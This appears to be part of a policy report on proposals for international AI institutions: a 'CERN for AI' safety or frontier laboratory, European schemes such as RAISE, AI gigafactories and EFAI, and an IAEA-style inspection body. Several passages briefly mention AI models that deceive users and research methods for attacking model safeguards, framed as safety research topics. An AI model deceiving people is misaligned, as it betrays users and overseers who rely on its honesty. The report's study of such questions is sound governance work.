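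Control over such a laboratory would matter far more than control over CERN. Brundage would keep the computers and models together but divide the power to make decisions about them, and require broader agreement for the most serious ones. People chosen at random might make some of these decisions. He also warns that a member with a secret project could use its vote to slow the laboratory down while its own project caught up. CERN's rule of one vote per state would not protect against this.

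Other plans focus on either studying risks or developing advanced AI. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, would use an international body to study risks, which he thinks it could do better than national or local bodies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a joint project to train frontier models on very large computer clusters. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends that a group of "bridge powers" develop advanced AI together. It argues that their strong data protection and rule of law could win them customers in industries that need reliable systems and control over them.

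As of April 2026, international proposals for governing computing power, including those of Ho and colleagues, were still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

### RAND's test from business strategy

Because "CERN for AI" has so many meanings, RAND looked for a way to compare them. It reviewed CERN's history and drew its five concepts from earlier writers' visions. RAND then proposed to assess the concepts with Porter's five forces, a tool that companies use to analyse a market, to judge how much value each could deliver and which coordination problems stand in its way.

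Michael Porter of Harvard introduced the five forces framework in 1979. It examines the threat of new competitors, the threat of substitutes, the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers, and the rivalry among existing firms (EBSCO, *Porter's Five Forces*). A business is in a strong position when these forces are weak. Colvin (2025), in *How the OpenAI vs Google battle looks*, applied the framework to the AI industry. He judged the threat from new competitors weak because entry is difficult, and the power of suppliers strong, especially that of chipmakers. He rated customers' power moderate to strong and the threat of substitutes medium.

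RAND's five concepts divide the field more finely, but a simple version of the test already separates the two main kinds of laboratory.

| Force | Laboratory that builds frontier models | Laboratory that only studies safety |
|---|---|---|
| New competitors | It would be the newcomer and face high barriers | Universities and non-profits can enter some areas cheaply |
| Suppliers | Chipmakers | Chipmakers, and the developers whose models it needs |
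| Customers | Governments and firms that can also buy from companies | Governments and developers, which would get most results free |
| Substitutes | Commercial and open-weight models | National institutes and companies' own safety teams |
| Rivalry | Direct competition with the leading developers | Mostly competition for staff |

A laboratory that builds its own AI models looks weak in nearly every respect unless existing developers join it, as Brundage intends. A safety laboratory has fewer rivals, but it depends on suppliers and has little to offer them in return. If Anthropic refused to provide a model, the laboratory could not get the same one elsewhere.

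Porter's tool was made for firms that need to earn a profit, so it is biased against the unprofitable work that a public laboratory exists partly to do. If few customers will pay for research, it may be useless, or it may benefit everyone but no company will finance it. The second is often true of safety research, so poor commercial prospects can be a reason to fund it publicly.

### How far the analogy holds

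An international AI laboratory would most likely share a large computer cluster. Like an accelerator, a cluster is expensive, but companies already own clusters and rent them out, whereas physicists can't do certain experiments without an accelerator. Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025) report in *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* that some people expect private firms to raise enough money for future models by themselves. If those people are right, a laboratory that builds models can't claim, as CERN can, that its work would otherwise be impossible.

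Unlike a collider, a computing cluster can be useful before it is finished. Chatham House points out that the chips and servers are modular, so a laboratory could start with a small installation and enlarge it quickly. But chips age faster than particle accelerators, and the members would have to keep buying new ones.

The bigger problem for safety research is access to models. CERN produces its own particle collisions, but a safety laboratory would have to ask companies for their frontier models. Ho and colleagues offer a partial solution. Researchers can develop evaluations and methods of attacking a model's safeguards through remote access, without holding the weights. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, does require the weights, but may not require those of the latest model. A laboratory could therefore start with older and open-weight models, although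 it might miss dangers that appear only in the newest ones.

Some useful research requires no computing cluster. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year to develop concepts for governing AI, as RAND did for nuclear strategy. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* observes that AI safety has neither a central facility nor a single goal like sequencing the human genome. Governments would have to agree on the research questions before they could know how large a cluster to buy.

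The analogy with CERN is weakest on commerce. Particle physics has practical uses, but they usually arrive by a long and indirect route. CERN (2026) found that patents citing its publications were mostly in electrical engineering and chemistry, with computer technology among the main areas. In AI, a better way to train a model can be worth a great deal to its owner within months, and a safety technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

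For this reason, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats the F-35 fighter as a better precedent for a project that builds frontier models. It also mentions a Franco-American aircraft engine and the satellite organisation Intelsat. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative names Airbus alongside CERN. Partners in such ventures have to agree who owns the technology and who may sell it. Brundage leaves these questions open, which is a serious gap in a plan that asks companies to hand over their trade secrets. For the safety laboratory, Ho and colleagues suggest publishing whatever others need for safety and licensing commercially valuable inventions to members cheaply.

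CERN's duty to publish would need similar changes. A laboratory could safely publish a method for scoring tests, but it should not publish the weights of a dangerous model or a working method for getting weapons advice from one. Many results would fall between these cases. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examined the risks of sharing research with a rival and found that protocols and verification mechanisms may be particularly suitable areas for cooperation. Research on these could be open even in a laboratory whose members distrust each other.

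Ho and colleagues would divide sensitive information between teams, control access to models and review results internally. Brundage would tell the public much about how the project worked, but would protect the model weights and limit who knew each technical secret. Both arrangements would be harder to run than CERN's rule of openness, because scientists cannot properly check a colleague's result without seeing how she obtained it. CERN's ban on military work would also be difficult to copy, because a model that finds faults in software can help to repair a hospital's computers or attack them, whatever the laboratory's charter permits. Brundage calls military use one of the hardest parts of his plan and has not decided whether to exclude it.

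CERN has an advantage in recruiting staff that no AI laboratory could have, because physicists cannot use a collider like CERN's at a company. The AI researcher Holger Hoos hopes that a CERN for AI would be a "beacon" for talent from around the world. Some researchers would surely come for the public mission, the computers and the freedom to publish. The British institute attracts such people despite its lower pay, though perhaps not for long. Chatham House says that a laboratory without the newest models might be less attractive to the people it wants to hire.

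Even if the laboratory recruited well, it could do harm by taking safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. Researchers may do better work and notice dangers sooner when they sit near the people training the model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also warns that a joint project could give companies a reason to do less safety research themselves. It recommends dual appointments, as do Ho and colleagues, so that a researcher could work for both a company and the laboratory. This would suit CERN's visiting system, in which universities pay most of the scientists. But a researcher paid by OpenAI might hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the company, and companies could gain too much influence over the laboratory's programme.

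CERN is thus a fairly good model for how a safety laboratory could be organised, but a rather poor one for what it would study. The same is true for a European laboratory. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) says that the one it proposes could not simply copy CERN's research structure.

### What a laboratory could add to the Network

The institutes in the Network choose their own projects and can drop them when a government changes its priorities. CERN's Council can set a minimum period for which participants must stay in a programme and a limit on what it may cost them. Such a commitment would be valuable for questions that take years to answer. For example, researchers might find a pattern inside a model that appears when the model is about to deceive a user. To learn whether the pattern reliably warns of deception, they would have to look for it in several later generations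 of models, preferably with the same team and methods. The Network's joint tests lasted months, and each used different models.

Shared computing would help members that have little of their own. At a common laboratory, a Kenyan team could apply for computer time, run its own experiment and repeat it if the results looked odd. Chatham House expects such a laboratory to bring in more researchers from countries without enough computing power. Those countries would first have to become members, or the members would have to invite their scientists.

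A common staff would also be better protected from political pressure. A rule like CERN's against taking instructions from governments would forbid anything like the American centre's reported informal link to the White House. The rule would not stop a large member from threatening to withhold money, but the threat would eventually become public, and the other members could vote on how to respond.

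The Convention gives CERN legal personality in its member states, so it can sign contracts and own equipment. An AI laboratory with the same status could make one agreement with a developer on behalf of all its members, with fixed rules on security and publication. Jones thinks it might be in a unique position to obtain models from several companies and compare them. The opportunity is real, but he seems too confident. Developers would still have to consent to a contract, and the British and American institutes, which have already obtained models from leading companies, could offer the support of governments that matter to those companies.

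The members could buy part of this without a new organisation, by enlarging the British-led Alignment Project or renting a cluster together. The best reasons for a treaty are a commitment that outlasts elections and a staff that works for all the members, which would be harder to get without one.

A laboratory would do little for some of the Network's other work. Some risks appear only when people use a system, so studying a model in Geneva would not show how it behaves in a Japanese hospital or a Canadian bank. National offices would still have to test models in local conditions and advise their own governments.

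### Would it speed up the race?

A laboratory meant to make AI safer might make it more powerful sooner. Brundage concedes that progress would probably accelerate in his third step, because combining the technical tricks that different companies know would yield better models. The laboratory would also have more computing power than any one company, and it could switch computers from automated safety research to capabilities research. He calls this step the most dangerous one if people do it carelessly.

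A laboratory that builds no models could contribute to the race too. Its research might help companies make their products more reliable and so sell them for more purposes. It would also bring many experts into contact with advanced models, which would make leaks more likely. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* lists the spread of technology with both civilian and military uses among the risks of joint safety research. Careful membership rules and good security would reduce this danger, but they would also make the laboratory less international.

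Brundage replies that the race itself causes much of the danger. When several companies are almost equal, each has a reason to release its next model before the safety work is finished. A single project far ahead of the others could stop to solve a problem without losing its lead, and a small competitor could not catch up just by being careless. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that if every additional frontier developer creates large risks, securing one joint project may be more efficient than securing many separate ones.

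The reply depends on the length of the lead. Suppose the laboratory is twelve months ahead and needs six months to fix a fault that makes its model deceive people. If its competitors continue at their usual pace, it can pause for the repair and still be six months ahead. If its lead were only four months, they would overtake it before it finished. A lead of four to six months, which the American institute measured over GLM-5.2, would not allow much of a pause. Brundage expects pooled talent and computing to produce a longer lead, but he accepts that competitors outside the project would limit how long it could slow down.

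The strength of the reply also depends on who joins. It would be strong if the leading developers merged their frontier work, since that would leave fewer competitors. If governments built a new laboratory while every company carried on as before, they would add a competitor, probably a slow one, without easing the pressure on the others. The merger is much harder to arrange because the most successful companies would have to give up their independence, and Brundage himself says the idea lacks a detailed plan that fits their interests and those of their governments.

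The joint project could also become a danger. A single laboratory with the most powerful AI in the world would attract thieves and any government or director who wanted to control it. Brundage proposes to guard against this with secure data centres, protection for whistleblowers and a wide distribution of votes. Nobody has tested such arrangements with so much at stake, and CERN's record offers little guidance because controlling a particle accelerator doesn't give anyone power over other countries.

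A safety laboratory avoids most of these problems by leaving frontier development to others. It could publish its evaluation methods, study older models in depth and keep dangerous findings within a small group. Its work might still help companies improve their products slightly faster, but that seems acceptable in exchange for better knowledge of how models fail. The case for a laboratory that builds frontier models is much weaker until the leading developers show that they would join it.

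## The European proposals and what governments have set up

Under the main European plans for a CERN for AI, European states and their partners would build capable models of their own, so the plans do not depend on the leading developers, nearly all of which are American or Chinese. The idea gained official backing in 2024, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to propose a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN".

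A think tank and a confederation of research laboratories have since worked out what such a body might look like, and the Commission and several governments have started smaller schemes. The latest is a non-profit laboratory that seven countries launched on 2 December 2026.

### A laboratory for trustworthy AI

One of the two plans comes from the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank that was sceptical about the EU's place in the Network. In its report of 2024, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, argued that nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI safe and reliable, and that Europe can leave the problem neither to foreign companies nor to regulation alone. Petropoulos and colleagues turned the argument into a design early in 2025. Their institution would work on general-purpose AI in four areas:

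- basic research into reliability and interpretability;
- scaling, which means building the most promising approaches into advanced systems;
- applications for problems such as climate change;
- hardware for responsible AI.

The first area is safety research in a fairly strict sense, while the second would also make the institution a developer. The four areas do not include testing other companies' models, so the EU AI Office and the national institutes would still have to do that, perhaps with better methods from the new laboratory.

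Petropoulos and colleagues modelled their plan for organising research on ARPA, the American defence research agency, following a suggestion in Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. Agencies of this type give programme directors money and considerable freedom to choose projects and pay outside teams. The European institution would have such directors, along with its own staff for work that needs tight security or close cooperation. If a university group found a promising way to detect when a model is guessing, a programme director could pay the group to develop the method on small models. The in-house team could then try it on a large model that no university could afford to train.

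The member countries would have ultimate control through a Member Representative Board. Two boards of independent experts would oversee the work, one focusing on the institution's mission and the other on scaling and deployment. They would only give guidance, so governments could apparently overrule experts who thought a model too dangerous to release. The experts' reservations might at least become public, since the design relies on transparency and public feedback.

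Juijn and colleagues also proposed one main site for the staff and one to five others for the computers. They asked for "multi-level security", with openness where it is responsible and secrecy where it is necessary. Visiting scientists could then work on a public method without access to the weights of the most capable model. Petropoulos and colleagues would add tiers of membership, so that more countries could join later without receiving all the sensitive technology. These levels of access would address part of the problem that a duty to publish like CERN's would cause for AI, but somebody would still have to decide which level each result belonged to.

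The institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Juijn and colleagues linked the sum to computing power, where Europe was far behind. The eight supercomputers in the EU's public network, EuroHPC, had about 32,000 AI chips in 2024, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million, 56 times as many, by the end of that year. The gap in computing power was even wider because most of the European chips were older. The EU, its member countries and private partners would provide most of the money. The institution would also earn money by licensing its technology and renting out spare computing capacity.

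Petropoulos and colleagues expect trustworthy AI to be good business too. They say that European companies trail American ones by 40 to 70 per cent in adopting AI, and they cite a finding by the consultancy Deloitte that organisations which trust AI are 26 per cent more likely to adopt it. But companies may have come to trust AI by using it, so the finding does not prove that more reliable models would close the gap. A hospital would surely pay for a model that never invents a dose, but it is much less likely to pay for research into whether the same model would help someone make a virus. An institution that earned part of its income from customers would need to set money aside for research into such dangers.

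### A public centre founded by treaty

The other plan comes from CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), a confederation of European AI research laboratories. In a December 2025 report, it called for a public research centre based on an international treaty. The confederation has wanted something similar since 2018, when its founders asked for a central facility with very large computers, linked to a network of laboratories across Europe. Researchers would visit the facility for limited periods, much as physicists do at CERN.

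The two plans differ most in their legal basis. The Centre for Future Generations would use a Joint Undertaking, a body the EU can create under its existing treaties and already uses for EuroHPC. CAIRNE's centre would need a new treaty, which takes longer. If the process moved as fast as it did for CERN's founders, a centre proposed in December 2025 would have its treaty in force in mid-2030. But a treaty would commit the states more firmly, and a publicly funded centre would have less reason to please companies. Such a centre would suit slow basic research better than an attempt to catch up with the leading developers.

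### From a research council to a virtual institute

The Commission took its first step towards the research council in November 2025, when it launched a pilot called RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The pilot has €107 million, about 0.3% of the three-year budget the Centre for Future Generations wanted. RAISE is a "virtual institute" that connects researchers, computers and data at existing institutions and has no campus of its own.

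RAISE covers both research on AI and the use of AI in other sciences. It can support safety research, but safety projects have to compete with many other subjects. As a virtual institute, it is also poorly suited to secret tests on unreleased models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* treats RAISE as a way to coordinate and better finance Europe's existing researchers. For research with security risks, it proposes a separate laboratory with its own staff.

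By then, von der Leyen had also applied the CERN comparison to a different project. In February 2025 she announced a partnership with industry to build AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training AI models, and called it "akin to a CERN for AI", according to Evertiq's *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development* (2025). The gigafactories are meant to be much larger than the EU's "AI factories", which are attached to public supercomputers.

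Petropoulos and colleagues thought the AI factories programme was too small and too scattered for frontier development, lacked a targeted research strategy, and had governance that was not designed for increasingly autonomous systems. The gigafactories partly address the first complaint. The other two still apply, because a computing centre mainly serves its users.

The EU opened the tender for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Avcioglu (2026), in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*, puts the public money at up to €10 billion and the expected private investment at €20 billion or more. The total is about what the Centre for Future Generations wanted for its institution, but it would pay for industry-led computing centres without a common research programme. The Commission said that technologies developed there would meet EU safety and security standards. This requirement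 applies to the centres' users and does not give anyone the task of studying safety.

Part of the public money is also uncertain. The Commission has allocated €1 billion and hopes for another €4 billion from the EU's next long-term budget, which is still under negotiation, according to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*. Members of the European Parliament and industry representatives have asked whether AI companies will want so much computing power, and whether the centres will deepen Europe's dependence on American chips. A senior Commission official replied that the existing machines were full and that other suppliers might contribute to a later upgrade.

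The Commission's schemes also include the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest for European developers. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* lists it among the measures for spreading AI in industry and the public sector. The contest may help a European company build a stronger model, but it does not create a lasting institution, and safety does not seem to be its main purpose.

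### The European Future AI Initiative

None of these schemes gave Europe a shared laboratory. France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch one, called the Frontier AI Initiative, in the first quarter of 2026. It was to be the best-funded non-profit initiative of its kind in the world. The Centre for Future Generations welcomed the plan and recommended using the founding of the British institute as a partial template, because that institute started with a strong purpose, political support and an agile structure.

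The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) of December 2026 is probably the successor to this plan, though the founders may have changed a good deal in between. The Élysée's launch text, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland as the initiators, together with the Commission. Of these seven countries, only France belongs to the Network in its own right. The founders want to keep AI talent in Europe and support open research that takes too long for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. They also hope start-ups will come out of it.

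Europe has trouble keeping AI researchers, but the problem is easy to exaggerate. Juijn and colleagues reported in 2024 that 71 per cent of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still worked there, while more than 13 per cent had left for the United States. They suspected that the very best were more likely to leave.

EFAI will consist of two organisations, a consortium and a laboratory. The participating states are preparing the consortium as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form through which EU member states can jointly own and run digital infrastructure. It will collect computing time from its members and from European facilities, and other states may join it. It will also hold the shares in the laboratory, a non-profit European company that will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them, as Libnanews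 explains.

An advisory committee will help choose the laboratory's leaders, its first research subjects and the rules for distributing public computing time. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany's Max Planck network and Menna El-Assady of ETH Zurich. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* also lists Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, as a member. The organisers expect to start operations in the second quarter of 2027, more than a year after the date planned for the Frontier AI Initiative.

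### How much computing the laboratory would have

The founders value the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million of this over five years, or €160 million a year. They include Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, and the American chipmaker AMD. Their yearly contribution is about twice the British institute's annual budget, but they will provide part of it as computing time and engineering help. They have not announced how much cash the laboratory will receive.

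The states plan to add up to 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU is the kind of processor that does most of the work in training AI, and one GPU-hour is the use of one such processor for an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the offer is equivalent to

100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400 processors running day and night.

The first table compares this with the planned gigafactories, using Antena 3's figures for their sizes and assuming that all their processors run continuously.

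| Centre | Processors | GPU-hours a year, millions | EFAI's hours as a share, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | 11,400 | 100 | 100 |
| Smaller gigafactory, lowest size | 25,000 | 219 | 46 |
| Smaller gigafactory, highest size | 75,000 | 657 | 15 |
| Larger gigafactory, lowest size | 40,000 | 350 | 29 |
| Larger gigafactory, highest size | 100,000 | 876 | 11 |

EFAI would thus have between a ninth and a little under half of one gigafactory. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, the offer would still be worth €200 million a year, more than the companies have pledged. But Paperjam's *IA* reports that each country still has to settle its exact commitment.

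Training a large model also depends on where the processors are, because thousands of them must exchange results constantly, and this works best when they are in the same building. If each of the seven countries offered an equal share on its own machines, the laboratory would have about 1,600 processors in each country. That would be much more useful for many separate experiments than for training one large model. Libnanews notes that the founders have not said which sites will provide the hours or whether enough processors can work together.

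A rough calculation shows what the laboratory could train if it did get them all in one place. Suppose each processor carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for a modern AI chip:

10⁸ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

Juijn and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took around 10²⁵ operations. A full year's computing would be enough to train about fourteen such models, or one that needs fourteen times as much computation, leaving none for experiments.

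The laboratory would also struggle to keep up with rising costs. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. If this continues, the cost will be about 150 times higher in the fifth year than in the first (3.5⁴ ≈ 150), while EFAI's pledges stay roughly the same. A budget that covered one frontier model in the first year would then cover less than 1 per cent of one.

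The founders seem to accept this, as they intend to look beyond large language models to subjects such as new learning methods, simulation, tools for scientific discovery, and models of the physical world. A model of the physical world might predict what happens to a stack of boxes when a robot pulls one out, rather than only describe it as a chatbot would. A small laboratory has a better chance of leading in such a field than of overtaking OpenAI in language models. But if it succeeds, the institutes will need new evaluations, because their current tests mostly cover models that write text or use software.

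### Safety in the missions

The second table shows how far safety research and evaluation belong to the announced work of the main schemes.

| Scheme | Main purpose | Safety research | Evaluation of other developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan of the Centre for Future Generations | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | One of four research areas | Not one of the four areas |
| RAISE | Coordinating AI research and its use in science | Possible, among many other subjects | Not its main purpose |
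| AI gigafactories | Computing power for companies, universities and public bodies | Up to the users | Up to the users |
| EFAI | Long-term AI research and European technological sovereignty | Not among the announced subjects | Not among the announced subjects |

CAIRNE has long asked for AI with a "human-centred focus". Safety fits well under that heading, but so does much else.

EFAI is the most interesting case because the earlier initiative had promised more. Its founders wanted models that were more capable, more reliable and better aligned with European values. The Centre for Future Generations urged them to make these aims precise by building the mission around interpretability, robustness and human agency, meaning that people should understand AI systems and be able to control them. The plans of December 2026 emphasize sovereignty and scientific breakthroughs.

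The laboratory could still take up safety, since its leaders have yet to choose the first programmes. The rules for computing time have not been written either. If the states reserved 5 per cent of the hours for safety research, scientists would have 5 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 570 processors running continuously. They could use this time to study open-weight models in depth and train many small ones to see how faults develop. They could share the results with the Network without any company's permission, if the laboratory's publication rules allowed it. The founders have promised open science but have not settled the licences for results, models or weights.

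### Has competitiveness displaced safety?

On 1 December 2026, EU ministers in Brussels called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to take a common position, and his government had proposed placing external evaluators inside the laboratories that develop advanced models. Germany's digital minister instead stressed that Europe had to catch up with the leading developers.

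The next day, European leaders met in Paris to launch EFAI and a series of industrial projects. The laboratory had a billion euros' worth of resources, while the call for a safety agreement had no funding. Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) quotes President Macron as saying that Europeans could win the race and wanted to. His office estimated that the projects of eight large companies could add as much as €150 billion a year to European output by 2030–2035. That evening, the office also published the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026).

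The charge is only half right, because competitiveness was part of the official plan from the start. When von der Leyen promised the research council in 2024, she said the aim was for Europe to become a global leader in AI innovation. The Centre for Future Generations then made trustworthiness central to its own version. Europe has also kept its AI Act and the AI Office. But the earlier emphasis on reliable models had seemed to offer a chance to make safety a central task of Europe's first shared laboratory, and that chance may now be lost.

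Supporters of a European laboratory reply that Europe cannot study or influence frontier models unless it can build them. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that an industry located mostly outside the EU is increasingly difficult to oversee, and that European leaders will have little say in the future of AI if they remain outsiders. Foreign suppliers can also withdraw access. Von der Leyen said at the Paris summit that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. Britain also briefly lost access to new American models in the autumn.

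There is also a scientific argument for a laboratory that trains its own models. Companies usually give outside testers a finished model, but researchers who want to know when a model learned to deceive people need copies from different stages of its training. They may also have to repeat the training with one change to find the cause. The laboratory could do this whenever it liked. Its engineers would also better understand what a developer could have done to prevent a fault, which would help Europe's regulators judge a company's excuses.

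But this kind of research does not always require a frontier model, and much other safety work, including the British institute's tests, requires no model training. Researchers can also download open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier. As for influence, the EU can set rules for foreign companies that sell in its market, whether or not Europe has a company to match OpenAI. The reply is strongest on independence, but even there, a laboratory supported by AMD would still rely on an American chipmaker.

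The reply also fits the Centre for Future Generations' plan much better than it fits EFAI. An institution with €10 billion a year might train a model close to the frontier and study it from the inside. EFAI has perhaps one-fiftieth of that money and intends to work mostly on other kinds of AI, so it will give European scientists little of the access that the argument is about. The best defence of EFAI is that one of its new methods may become important later, in which case Europe would be able to study the technology from the start. The laboratory would need to hire scientists to do that work alongside the development.

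## The case for an inspection body modelled on the IAEA

A shared laboratory would leave the leading developers free to work as they do now. Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" want states to agree on limits for advanced AI and send inspectors to check that everyone complies.

Supporters of an inspection body argue that AI safety needs enforcement more than it needs research. Developers already know many ways to make their work safer, such as testing a model on computers with no internet connection. But precautions take time, and a careful company may fall behind a careless one. More research would not change this. Supporters would therefore begin with "red lines", things that no developer may do or build, and then create an authority to verify compliance, because a government will not respect a limit for long if it suspects its rivals of ignoring it.

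This is convincing where people know what the safe practice is, as with the internet connection. But researchers have no reliable test for whether a model would always do what its developer intended, so no inspector could check that, and some limits could not be set until the research is done.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

The IAEA's right to inspect depends on a state's consent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Each must also conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control (IAEA, 2015).

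The state then declares the type, quantity, location and use of its material, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics*. The inspectors must verify that this declaration is correct and complete, the Arms Control Association notes. The state must also describe the purpose, capacity and layout of its facilities and report when material moves between "material balance areas", the zones for which operators keep separate accounts. NNSA's *Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement (CSA) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the American nuclear security agency, lists these duties.

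Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site. For each zone, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 89.5 kg, the missing half kilogram could be due to measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. The measurement error grows with the size of the plant. At a plant that handled 8,000 kg a year, a measurement accurate to within 1 per cent could be off by 80 kg, enough for several bombs. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras, take samples and study satellite images. The IAEA reported that its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024.

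When inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's director general informs its 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can declare that the state has not complied and report it to the UN Security Council. It did so with Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993, according to the US Department of Energy (2021). The Council can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

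Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA calls this amount a "significant quantity" and sets it at 8 kg for plutonium. It defines the term as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). The figure allows for losses during manufacture and is not the smallest amount that could make a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg.

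The size of a significant quantity helps determine how often inspectors visit, because they want to arrive before anyone could divert that much unnoticed. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the loss of that much within a month. Moore calculates that if the IAEA adopted the American figure for plutonium, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. Member states would have to pay for the extra visits, so the choice of figure is political as well as technical. But once member states have chosen a figure, inspectors in any country can weigh the material and compare the result with it.

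### What inspectors can miss

In 1991 the IAEA discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons programme and had hidden part of it inside its declared nuclear programme. The inspectors had concentrated on the material Iraq declared. The IAEA's Board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access. States that accept it must report on the manufacture of sensitive equipment and on some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice, according to the IAEA. The Protocol is optional, and 125 states had one in force by 2015.

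States with little or no nuclear material have lighter duties. Under the oldest version of these rules, they need not send an initial report, and the IAEA cannot carry out checks there. The IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to reach a credible conclusion about them.

Iran shows what happens when inspectors lose access. They have not been able to visit its key nuclear facilities since Israel and the United States attacked some of them in June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent:

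440 kg × 0.60 = 264 kg of uranium-235

264 kg / 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

The IAEA told Iran in July 2025 that a check of its declared nuclear material was overdue. In November 2026 it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of that material. By then the IAEA's Board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Because of the safeguards, other governments knew precisely how much material inspectors could no longer verify, but the safeguards could not restore the inspectors' access.

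### Who has asked for an IAEA for AI

Shortly before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and others called for an AI safety treaty. It would limit the computation used to train any one model and create a compliance commission similar to the IAEA, according to PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023). They also wanted a CERN for AI safety, so they evidently thought the two bodies could coexist.

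In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked for international red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* pointed out that the group did not say what the lines should be. On 1 December 2026, EU ministers were still calling for a global agreement.

The heads of two leading AI companies also favour oversight, though not necessarily by an international inspectorate. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on Finra, the industry-funded body that polices Wall Street under US government supervision. Developers would submit frontier models to it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of entering the American market. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency that could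 block unsafe models, like the aviation regulator. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* noted that Hassabis had not explained how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day in early December. Their support would make inspections much easier to arrange. But a company risks little by asking for limits in general, and it may be less supportive when somebody proposes to inspect its own computers.

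Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes that an international body check governments instead of companies. The body would first make sure that each state required developers to register models, disclose information and set "tripwires", warning signs that trigger further precautions. Later it could verify how well states enforced these rules, and states that failed to enforce them might lose access to foreign markets. Such a body would need fewer inspectors and see fewer trade secrets than one that inspected companies directly. But it would have to trust the national authorities, some of which might be reluctant to find fault with their country's most valuable companies.

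### The leaders' Call

Governments have given the idea cautious support in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Twenty-two political leaders signed it at the launch, including the leaders of Germany, Spain, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Five of the Network's ten members were represented: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission.

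The leaders made three demands:

- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks;
- governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help all regions obtain scientific expertise and trusted evaluation;
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

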